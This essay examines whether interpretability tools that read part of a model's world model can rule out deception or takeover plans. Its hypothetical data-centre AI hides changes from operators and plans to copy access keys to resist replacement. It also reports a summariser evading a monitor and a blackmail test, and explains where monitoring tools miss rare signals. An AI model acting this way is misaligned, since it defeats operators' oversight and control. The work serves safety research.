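# Can the readable part of an AI model's world model rule out deception or takeover plans in the rest?

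## What is being inferred, and from what?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers can translate some of what a network represents into concepts that people use, such as a city, a bug in a program, or the suspicion that a document is fake. They cannot translate most of what goes on inside a large model. The work matters for safety because a model's own answers are weak evidence of its honesty. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, compares questioning a model about deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, which is of some use but plainly unreliable. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of catching tendencies to lie or to seek power, along with many other faults.

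Researchers can currently scan only part of an AI model's world model, which is what the model represents about how things are and what will happen, as distinct from what it outputs. If they find no deception or takeover plans in the part they can read, how much can they conclude about the rest?

Suppose an AI system runs a data centre. It assigns computing jobs to machines, manages power and cooling, installs updates and sends the human operators a report every morning. Researchers can recognise some of the concepts inside it, including "operator", "shutdown" and "audit log" (the record of changes that people check afterwards), but most of the activity in the network has no label. They watch the recognised concepts for a week. "Shutdown" becomes active when an operator schedules maintenance, and "audit log" when the system writes an entry. An inspection like this, which finds no sign of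 deception or of a takeover plan in the readable part, is a clean reading.

### The tools

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token at every layer, it holds a long list of numbers, or vector, called an activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, describes this vector as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little beyond the current token, and by the last it holds what the model needs to predict the next token.

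A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations that stands for one concept or property. The further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which works as long as only a few are active at a time. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn that researchers use the word "feature" both for the direction inside the model and for the thing in the world it stands for. Identifying a direction does not establish what it stands for. For example, a direction that becomes active whenever a shutdown is discussed might stand for shutdowns or for maintenance notices in general.

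A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one chosen property from a model's activations. To build one for "shutdown", they would collect activations from texts about shutdowns and from texts about other things, then fit a boundary between the two groups. Researchers therefore have to think of a property before they can probe for it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also points out that probes pick up correlations, so the model may not use what a probe detects.

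A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers work out what each entry stands for afterwards, so they do not have to choose the concepts in advance. The sum does not match the original activation exactly, so part of the activation remains unexplained.

Two other techniques change the model's processing rather than just observe it. In an ablation, researchers remove a representation while the model is working and see what it can no longer do. For example, they could remove "audit log" from the data-centre system and test whether it can still answer questions about the log. In a swap, they replace the representation of one concept with that of another and see whether the output changes to match. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude,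 the company's model, is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but a representation of it is active partway through the processing. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden objective or a habit of writing subtly sabotaged code. Because they know the flaw is there, they can check whether a detection method finds it.

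### The readable part and the rest

The readable part of a world model, which some authors call "legible" or "interpretable", consists of the representations that current tools can translate into human concepts. The unreadable part is everything else the model represents and computes, and it is hard to read for several largely unrelated reasons.

Some of the unread part has not been decoded yet. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its older models, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. The data-centre system might have an ordinary concept of a spare access key that nobody has found yet. More effort and bigger dictionaries would help, though the decoded concepts may not be representative of the rest. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that much of the error left by sparse autoencoders can be predicted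 from the activation itself. Random noise could not be predicted this way, so the method may systematically miss certain kinds of structure.

Other representations have no human counterpart. A small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) learned to do it with Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves. People would simply carry. Sharkey and colleagues use the case to show how foreign a network's method can be even on an easy task. Researchers eventually worked out the network's method, so a representation without a human counterpart need not stay unintelligible forever. But someone has to construct the concept before any tool can report it.

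The hardest case is computation so diffuse that there is no single thing to name. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind illustrate this with a chess program that searches through possible moves. The program may play discovered attacks (moving one piece to open a line of attack for another) so regularly that an opponent can plan around the habit. Yet it may contain nothing that stands for "discovered attack", because the search finds each one afresh. A bigger dictionary would not help, because there is no entry to add. They doubt that language models work in exactly this way and use the program to prove that such patterns are possible. In the data centre, thousands of small automatic choices about wording and timing could leave the operators badly informed without any part of the system representing that result.

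### Lies, deception and takeover plans

*Lying and Deception* sets out the standard philosophical account, on which a liar asserts something they believe to be false in order to deceive. Several philosophers have dropped the requirement of an intent to deceive. Both versions require a statement, so nobody can lie by omission, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008).

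Deception means causing a false belief on purpose, and lying is only one way to do it. The data-centre system lies if it reports "no changes last night" while representing that it altered the backup schedule. It also deceives if it tries to make the operators believe nothing happened by leaving the alteration out of a report they take to be complete. A perfect lie detector would miss this omission because the report contains no false statements. Jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes all produce falsehoods without deception.

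It is difficult to tell whether something deceives on purpose. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect can mislead predators only with its body. A dog that whines at the door without needing to go out may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes, and would play differently against an opponent who believed something else. One way to place the dog on this scale is to see whether it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it does, habit is the likelier explanation.

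It can be just as hard to tell whether a trained model is planning to deceive. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal something, or it may have acquired a reflex for writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect the reflex because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could settle it. The summaries would read the same in both cases, but an inspector looking for a plan would find one only in the first.

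A takeover plan is a course of action, represented in a model, that would give the model control that people did not grant and could not easily take back. The data-centre system would have one if it represented steps for moving the power controls and access keys to accounts that only it could use. Such a plan need not involve any falsehood until somebody asks about it, and most deception has nothing to do with takeover.

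A system may also have no plan now but be disposed to form one later. Suppose the data-centre system has no plan of any kind on Wednesday, but would start making one on Friday if it learned that a replacement was due on Monday. An inspection on Wednesday would correctly find no plan, but it would be wrong to conclude that the system will never resist replacement. Part of the problem is that a disposition resides in the network's weights, the numbers that training fixes and that stay the same from one input to the next, while probes and sparse autoencoders read activations. Sharkey and colleagues stress that activations pass through the network's mechanisms but are not those mechanisms. Researchers can look for a disposition by giving the system news of its replacement and reading the activations that follow, but only if they think of that particular news.

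### Can a model intend anything?

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) holds that current systems can neither lie nor con, because lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it, whereas a language model has only the formal relations between words in its training texts. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that memorisation and table look-up do not fully explain what these models do, and that internal representations of the kind found in biological cognition drive part of their behaviour. The spider experiment favours Yetman, because the answer depended on an intermediate result that appeared nowhere in the text, and changing that result changed the answer in the appropriate way. The experiment does not show an intention to mislead anyone. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats representation as only the first requirement for beliefs and desires,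 and robust dispositions to act as a second.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system literally has beliefs and goals. This definition is sensible for regulators, who care about what systems do to people. It is less useful for inspecting a network because, as Williams and colleagues observe, looking for deception in a model's internals makes sense only if deception partly consists of internal states.

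*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which draws on the history of research into ape language, offers a more helpful requirement. To deceive, an agent must mislead others while privately keeping an accurate representation of how things are. Inspectors can therefore look for a mismatch between what the model represents as true and what it asserts. They would also have to show that the accurate representation works as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose conditions for that in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). In earlier work, they had already insisted that a state that carries information does not count as a belief unless the system uses it.

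In practice, it is hard to tell what a language model believes and wants. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to give up that identity. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed, in which case its false statements about itself were sincere. Observers can infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour because they can assume a few basic drives, such as hunger and fear. A language model's beliefs and goals are both in doubt, and the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two.

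How much an inspection could establish also depends on what counts as having a belief or an intention. Representationalism requires an explicit internal structure that expresses the belief or intention, so a complete reading of the network would show whether the model has it. Smith and colleagues prefer the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts its behaviour. An explicit representation might then be enough for the belief, but the belief could exist without one. Dennett's view makes it easier to attribute deceptive intent to a model, but gives less assurance that the intent is explicitly represented inside it. A modest test is enough for the data centre case. The system misleads on purpose if its output depends on the effect it will have on the operators' beliefs, and would change if that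 effect changed. It remains open whether this dependence can be found in any readable part of the system.

### From a clean reading to a conclusion

The step from a clean reading to an honest model rests on three premises.

The readings must be faithful, which means that researchers interpret the model's representations correctly and that the model uses them. A direction labeled "shutdown" that actually tracks maintenance notices fails the first condition. A representation fails the second if it is like a scoreboard, Anthropic's comparison for something that follows a game without affecting it. Researchers can test for this by swapping one representation for another and checking whether the model's output changes. How far the premise holds depends on how much of a model researchers can read today, and how well.

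The inference works only if the two parts are linked, so that deception in the unreadable part would leave a readable trace. Without that link, finding no deception in the readable part is evidence only about that part. The trace must also be distinguishable from honest work. An honest data-centre system represents operators, shutdowns and audit logs because its job involves them, and a plan to evade the operators would use the same concepts in a different arrangement. Whether the link exists depends partly on whether a plan against people would have to use concepts people share, and whether complex planning has to pass through readable representations, such as the word-like ones that Anthropic calls the J-space. Researchers can also test the premise by searching for kinds of deception that could leave no readable sign. The link might not be needed if checking predicted consequences could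 replace reading the plan, which is the aim of research on eliciting latent knowledge.

The link must also hold in new situations and after further training. Researchers learn what deception looks like inside a model from the examples they have, then rely on that finding in a data centre those examples never covered, perhaps after several updates to the model. Smith and colleagues note that a detector can generalise only if a consistent mechanism operates whenever the model deceives, and they say that whether one exists is an empirical question. Tests on models known to deceive are the most direct check.

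How firmly the premises must hold depends on how strong a conclusion one wants. The weakest is that a clean reading is some evidence against deception. This requires only that a deceptive model be less likely than an honest one to give a clean reading:

P(clean reading | deceptive) < P(clean reading | honest)

The left-hand side is the miss rate. A link that works occasionally is enough to satisfy the inequality, provided honest models rarely cause false alarms.

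A numerical bound requires more evidence. To say that the chance of deception is below one in a thousand, researchers need an upper limit on how often their method misses deception, an estimate of how often honest models produce a clean reading, and an estimate of how likely deception was before they looked. They can then calculate how far a clean reading should lower the probability, but the miss rate is hard to measure. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks the unambiguous examples of strategic deception needed to measure it. Amodei's brain scan, with its high probability of catching problems, would support a numerical bound.

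People usually use "ruling out" to mean exclusion, which requires a miss rate of zero. Every form of deception the model is capable of would have to leave a trace that the tools recognise, in every situation the conclusion covers. If the model could mislead its operators in even one way that involves no readable concept, a clean reading would not exclude deception, even if it were still good evidence against every other form.

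## How much of a model can be read today?

Researchers at Anthropic once hoped to make every part of a model readable. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wanted good reason to believe that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. Nobody knew how to show that, but they thought listing every feature in the network would be a promising start. This hope is called enumerative safety. An inspector with a complete list could say that no feature in the model is dangerous, not just that none of those found so far is, and would not need to ask whether the readable part is a good guide to the rest.

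A complete list of a model's features would not by itself rule out a harmful plan, because harmless features can combine to form one. Elhage and colleagues saw such a list as a step towards showing that certain circuits, or connected groups of features, do not exist. Amodei says that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, there would still be a gap between that knowledge and practical use.

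Nobody has yet been able to produce the list. Networks pack in more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. This makes a single neuron respond to many unrelated things, so nobody can read the features off one neuron at a time. Sparse autoencoders were designed to separate the features. They worked on a tiny one-layer model in 2023, and by 2024 Anthropic was applying them to Claude 3 Sonnet. If Amodei's guess of a billion concepts is right, the 30 million features found there are about 3% of the total. By 2025 Anthropic had stated a more modest goal of interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

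The 3% depends on a guess about how many concepts there are. Researchers usually measure coverage in ways that do not require one.

### How good is the copy?

Variance explained measures how closely a reconstruction, such as a sparse autoencoder's sum of dictionary entries, matches the original activation. Activations vary from token to token, and the score is the share of that variation which the reconstruction reproduces:

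variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the copy is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 means it is perfect. Large and frequent differences between activations dominate the score, whether or not they matter much, while small or rare ones barely affect it. A perfect copy would score 1 even if nobody could interpret the entries it was made of.

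Loss recovered tests whether the rest of the network can work with the copy. Researchers overwrite the activation with its reconstruction, let the model carry on, and measure its loss, a number that rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. They compare this with the loss when they delete the activation altogether:

loss recovered = (loss after deletion − loss with reconstruction) / (loss after deletion − original loss)

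Suppose the data-centre system has a loss of 2.0 normally, 10.0 after deletion and 2.2 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction recovers 7.8 of the 8.0 points, or 97.5%. This high percentage is weak evidence that the reconstruction is accurate, because deletion damages the model so badly that almost any sensible copy would do well by comparison.

A stricter measure converts the same loss into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Suppose the developers trained a version of the system with a tenth of the compute, and its loss was 2.2. Using the copy that recovered 97.5% of the loss then lowers the system's performance as much as a 90% cut in training compute would. This scale better reflects the damage, because the last few tenths of a point separate a capable model from a mediocre one. It doesn't show which abilities were lost, though, because a model trained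 with less compute and a model running on damaged activations can have the same average loss and fail at quite different things.

Both ways of scoring the loss usually average over ordinary text. An opportunity to mislead the operators might hardly ever come up in it.

### The error that remains

Some researchers call whatever a sparse autoencoder fails to reproduce its dark matter. By 2024 they knew that this error shrinks as dictionaries grow, but that it seems to approach a floor above zero:

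error ≈ floor + a × (dictionary size)^(−b)

Here a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. If the curve holds, no dictionary of this type, however large, will capture everything.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined what the error consists of. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several small open models made by Google and Meta, then tried to predict the autoencoders' errors by applying a linear formula to the activations. In most cases, the formula accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size. It predicted the full error, including its direction, less accurately, capturing between 15% and 72% of it depending on the autoencoder, and about half overall.

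Predicting an error doesn't show what it means, but it helps separate error that a bigger dictionary might remove from error that it might not. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if it contained features the autoencoder had not yet learned. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across a wide range of dictionary sizes when the number of entries active at once was held fixed. It fell somewhat in other layers.

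Engels and colleagues then trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the other, and its entries were about five percentage points less interpretable. These gaps are small, so the unpredictable part's failure to shrink is better evidence that some of the error is of a different kind, although it comes from models far smaller than the ones people worry about.

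The model uses both parts of the error. When Engels and colleagues added either one back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the amount added. A better procedure for choosing dictionary entries cut the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the unpredictable part. Large autoencoders also tended to do badly on the same tokens as small ones. Gaps that recur in the same places could hide the same step of a plan from one autoencoder after another, whereas random gaps would probably leave some of a long plan visible.

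Newer designs do not seem to have solved this. According to *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, recent tools find more interpretable and robust directions, but there has been no progress in understanding the error, which may be irreducible.

### Labels and circuit diagrams

Researchers can read a reconstruction only if they know what its entries stand for. There are millions of entries, so researchers use a language model to label them. In the version that Engels and colleagues used, the language model describes each entry based on the texts on which that entry is most active. It then predicts, from the description alone, whether the entry will be active on other texts.

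Another measure of coverage is the share of dictionary entries whose labels pass such a test. Features missing from the dictionary do not lower this score, so a thousand well-labelled entries would score 100% even if the model had a million features. The test also covers only when an entry becomes active, which Sharkey and colleagues treat as separate from its downstream effects. And a label that passes on ordinary text can fail in important cases, as in some experiments where features labelled as deception stayed inactive while the model deceived.

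A list of labelled features does not show how one feature leads to another. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, diagram how features influence one another and the model's answer on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first replace the parts of the network that process each token separately with a trained substitute made of features that researchers can try to label. They then trace how much each active feature contributes to later ones and prune the weak contributors. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains, but it can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

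Ameisen and colleagues tested the substitute against an 18-layer model, using prompts that the model completed correctly but without great confidence. The substitute chose the same next token half the time. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add an error term wherever the two differ, which makes the outputs match exactly. This match doesn't show that anyone understands the model, because the error terms guarantee it and nobody can interpret them.

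The graphs also take as given the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, so they show what information moved but not why. If the data-centre system looked up the operators' holiday calendar before writing a report, its reason for looking might be the most incriminating part.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a substitute containing 30 million features. By their own rough estimate, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They understand a much smaller share of the model itself, because even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of its mechanisms.

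Some of those successes are convincing. In a swap like the one between spider and ant, Lindsey and colleagues replaced features for Texas with ones for California, and the model named Sacramento instead of Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They also found that Claude often chooses a rhyming word before it writes the line that will end with it, but they found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either Claude had not planned ahead or the substitute model had no feature for the word. Likewise, if an inspector finds no takeover plan, either the model has none or the substitute model has no features for it.

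A graph can also give the correct answer while misrepresenting the steps that led to it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests Anthropic's type of substitute on a toy model whose true workings are known. The substitute can turn a chain of several steps into direct links that produce the same behaviour, and common training penalties that favour using few features encourage this. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary.

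The missing steps could be the ones that reveal intent. Suppose the data-centre system goes from "the operators are away" to "nobody will check the log" to "leave out the change". A diagram that omits the middle step would make the omission from the log look like a careless habit of writing shorter reports during holidays.

### Turning activations into sentences

The newest tools describe an activation in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to turn an activation into a short text, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original. This reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so they first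 train both copies on ordinary summaries, which keeps the descriptions in plain language. To check whether the descriptions contain a private code, they paraphrase them or translate them into French. The rebuilt activations get only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

On three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.6, these natural-language autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance, but this is not the share of their sentences that are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims, which further training did not reduce. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than claims about its details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

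These checks work because researchers can compare the description with the text that the model was reading. They can't do this for claims about what the model believes or intends, so they look for indirect confirmation. In one experiment, a user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation and changed the activation to match. Claude gave odd numbers much more often, so the description had captured something that affected the choice. A similar edit, meant to change a word planned for a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse", succeeded only about half the time.

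Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of the tool in which an AI auditor tried to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. With the tool, but without access to the training data that had implanted the motive, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the tool, it succeeded in less than 3%, even when it had other interpretability tools. That is a large improvement, but the auditor still missed the motive in more than four out of five attempts.

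The results also depend on which layer researchers examine. In the same model, descriptions from a layer just before the middle mentioned the motive, while those from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the odd behaviours it caused but not the motive. Describing each activation also takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

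A more worrying miss came from a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In some runs, the model wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each long response and detected this suspicion less often than the model stated it. Sparse sampling explains part of the shortfall, but even the descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it. The tool could therefore also miss thoughts that the model does not write down.

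Activation oracles are models that answer researchers' questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some and found that simple rewording could shift their scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about making a brand name memorable. They blame their minimal training recipe for some of this, but the question itself also hints at a plausible answer. If an inspector asks whether the data-centre system is hiding something and the oracle answers "no", it may have read that from the activation or just guessed well.

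Both kinds of tool may pick up information that probes and sparse autoencoders miss because it is not stored along simple directions. But both kinds are language models, so they can infer things the activation does not contain.

### A 95% score that misses the decisive feature

Suppose the data-centre system has a feature for "nobody will check this". It is active on one token in 10,000, and on those tokens it decides whether the morning report will mention a change to the backups. Let the activations have a total variance of 100, and let the feature add a vector of length 10 whenever it is active. On those tokens it is as large as the typical distance between an activation and the average. Across all tokens, if it varies independently of everything else, it contributes a variance of only about

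10² × 1/10,000 = 0.01

An autoencoder that explains 95% of the variance leaves 5% unexplained. If it lacks this feature, the omission accounts for one five-hundredth of that 5%, so adding the feature would raise the score from 95% to 95.01%.

Leaving the feature out would also barely change the loss recovered. Suppose the omission raises the loss by 3 points, a severe error, on the tokens where the feature matters. Averaged over all tokens, the increase is 0.0003. In the earlier example, where deleting the activation raised the loss by 8 points, this would lower the score by less than 0.004 percentage points.

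Training makes such an omission likely. An autoencoder with a limited dictionary reduces its error most by learning features that are active often. Engels and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders were more likely to learn a feature for something, such as a city, animal or food, the more often it occurred. A thought that occurs once in 10,000 tokens would be among the last to get a feature.

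The more useful measure for a clean reading is causal share, which is how much of a behaviour depends on representations that researchers can read. Suppose the system leaves the change out of its report on 80 of 100 test nights, and would never do so without an internal cause that the researchers want to find. They overwrite its activations with the readable reconstruction and run the same nights again. If it now leaves the change out on only 8 nights, the readable part alone produces a tenth of the effect, and anyone watching that part is missing most of what drives the omission. If it leaves the change out on 76 nights, the readable part produces 95% of the effect. The reconstruction could explain 95% of the variance in the activations in either case. A small part of the activation can also matter a great deal. The J-space, for example, accounts for little of the variance, but swaps within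 it change the model's answers.

Causal share is harder to measure than variance. Overwriting activations can put a network into states that never occur in normal use. When researchers remove one pathway, another may compensate, so the shares of different parts need not add up to 100%. Researchers also have to produce each behaviour before they can measure its causal share. They can do this for routine reports, but for a deception nobody has yet seen from the system, they would have to assume that it uses the same readable concepts as the work they have tested.

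## Would a plan against people have to use concepts people share?

Even a kind of deception that nobody has yet seen would arguably use readable concepts, because a plan has to be about something. A system that misleads its operators on purpose has to represent what they believe. A system that plans to take control from them has to represent who has control now, how they supervise it and what resources it would need. If researchers can read these human concepts, a plan that uses them should leave a trace in the readable part, even if the planning itself is unreadable.

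Suppose the data-centre system learns that the operators will replace it on Monday. It plans to keep control by copying the access keys to an account that only it can use. Each step requires certain concepts, but so does some honest task:

| Step of the plan | Concepts it needs | Honest task that needs them too |
|---|---|---|
| Work out that replacement is coming | operators, replacement, Monday | Preparing the handover |
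| Find out who could prevent the copying | operators, access rights, shifts | Deciding whom to alert in a power failure |
| Copy the keys to a new account | access key, account, permission | Backing up the keys before an update |
| Keep the operators from noticing | audit log, what the operators believe | Leaving out of a report what they already know |

The system has to distinguish access keys from other files to copy them, and it can't deliberately keep the copying out of the audit log unless it represents that the log would record it. Researchers who can read the concepts "access key" and "audit log" should therefore see both become active, whatever method the system uses to plan. However, they would also see both become active during the honest tasks.

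The argument covers only plans, so it doesn't apply to habits that happen to mislead people, and it may not apply to a deception assembled from innocent steps. It also assumes that the system divides up the world roughly as people do.

### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks very different learners will settle on roughly the same concepts that people use in everyday thought. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the observation that a little information about a physical system is usually enough to predict its effects far away. For example, a technician can predict whether a server room will overheat from its temperature and airflow, without knowing the position of every air molecule. Wentworth proposes that everyday concepts are short summaries of this kind. He presents the hypothesis as an empirical claim that still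 needs testing.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can be certain that its concept translates into another's. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything that connects X₁ with X₂. Alice can be certain that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

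mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once you know Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Redundancy means that you can work out Λ from either observable alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is close to being a natural latent, because you can work it out from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one portion give no further information about those of a distant one.

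The proof is short. Bob's variable explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must contain any information that both of them contain. By redundancy, X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, so Bob's variable does too. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so Alice can be certain of a translation only if each observable alone determines Λ.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider someone who flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same for another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is almost fair, the same side will come up more often both times. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, an agent that knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch, compared with 1 bit for a pure guess.

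In the data centre, "running on backup power" is probably close to a natural latent, because readings from any part of the building would reveal it and it explains why they all change together. "What the night operator believes about the backups" is much less likely to be one, because a single message or mouse click rarely reveals what someone believes, so the redundancy condition fails. The system's version of that concept might still translate into ours, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

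Even a guaranteed translation would not be enough for an inspector. The theorem establishes that the human concept is some function of the system's variables, but that function could be too complicated for a probe to find. The guarantee also covers only the information in the human concept. The system's variables can contain other information, which may have no translation.

The hypothesis could be true even if this mathematics is the wrong way to describe it. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner separate the broad claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of those abstractions. They also criticise the research programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

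Most of the experimental evidence comes from comparing AI models with each other. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence was an artefact of model size. Some similarity measures give wide networks a positive score even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deep networks more chances to match by luck.

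To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that images no longer went with their own captions, repeated the entire search many times, and took a high score among the shuffled results as the threshold for chance. They then rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as 0. They applied this to 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model, using 1,024 images and their accompanying texts. One standard measure, linear CKA, compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 afterwards. A second measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Its correlation stayed near 0.85. Chance has little effect on this measure, since two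 unrelated models would share only about 1% of their neighbours.

Capable models are therefore more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how close they place them. Two models might both place "shutdown" near "maintenance", but only one might represent them as almost synonymous.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, show that this agreement isn't confined to near neighbours. They joined all the items in each model into a single network, using the smallest total length of links, and counted the links that two models had in common. This agreement also generally increased with model capacity. They then reduced the credit for a shared link according to how much the two models disagreed about its length:

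credit = exp(−|log(length in model A) − log(length in model B)| / τ)

Lengths are relative to each model's own scale, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. When τ is 1, a link that is twice as long in one model as in the other earns half credit. At their strictest setting, 0.0001, even a 1% difference earns almost no credit. Unsurprisingly, the trend towards greater agreement flattened as the test became this strict. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the original hypothesis requires one of the strongest possible kinds of agreement, while the evidence for it from shared neighbours supports one of the weakest.

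An inspector may not need the strongest kind of agreement between models, because recognising a concept probably depends more on which things a model groups together than on the exact distances between them. The larger problem is that these experiments used captioned images and videos, with fairly old language models such as BLOOM and LLaMA, so they are weak evidence about concepts like "permission" or "oversight". They also compare models with each other rather than with people, and two models could share a concept that no person has.

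*Semantic Convergence* (2025) compares language models and finds that their features match most closely in the middle layers. Groups of features about the same subject also match well. Part of this evidence comes from SVCCA, one of the measures whose upward trend largely vanished when Gröger and colleagues calibrated it. The models may well share features, but the high scores don't reliably show how much they share.

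Anything that predicts people has to take their social concepts into account, because people act on them. These concepts could be harder to share than physical ones because they depend on human instincts and history. A learner with neither might have no reason to arrive at our idea of fairness just by observing the physical world. But the operators in the data centre approve or block changes based on what counts as an "authorised change", even though that may be an accident of company history. A system that plans around the operators needs something very like that concept. A language model has also read a great deal of text by people who use it.

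### Reading the world model but not the plans

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Thane Ruthenis imagines tools that let people read and edit everything an advanced AI knows about the world, but not its plans, thoughts or values. He argues that these tools would be enough to align the AI.

People want AI to care about abstract things, such as human welfare or faithful obedience, but training can reward only what they can measure. With a readable world model, they could find the AI's own concept of what they want and train the AI to pursue it. They could also keep only the world model and train a new decision-maker to use it, which would not inherit any goals from the old one. Ruthenis also suggests that people might write the planning procedure themselves if they understood intelligence better.

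In the data centre, the second approach would mean keeping the system's knowledge of servers, power and people, and discarding whatever had been making its decisions. If the old system had a plan to copy the access keys, nobody would need to find it. The proposal therefore avoids relying on a clean reading, but gives no reason to trust one. If people only retrain the original AI, they still don't know whether it has a plan.

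Ruthenis expects the world model to be easier to read than the rest of the AI because so many parts have to use it. If the planner and hundreds of specialised habits all use the concept "operator", it helps to store that concept in one consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could then read the whole world model at once. Plans also need some consistency because later planning has to use them, but he thinks their format could be much more complicated and might differ between humans and AIs, or from one AI to another. He says plans might use the same format as the world model, though he wouldn't count on this working out perfectly.

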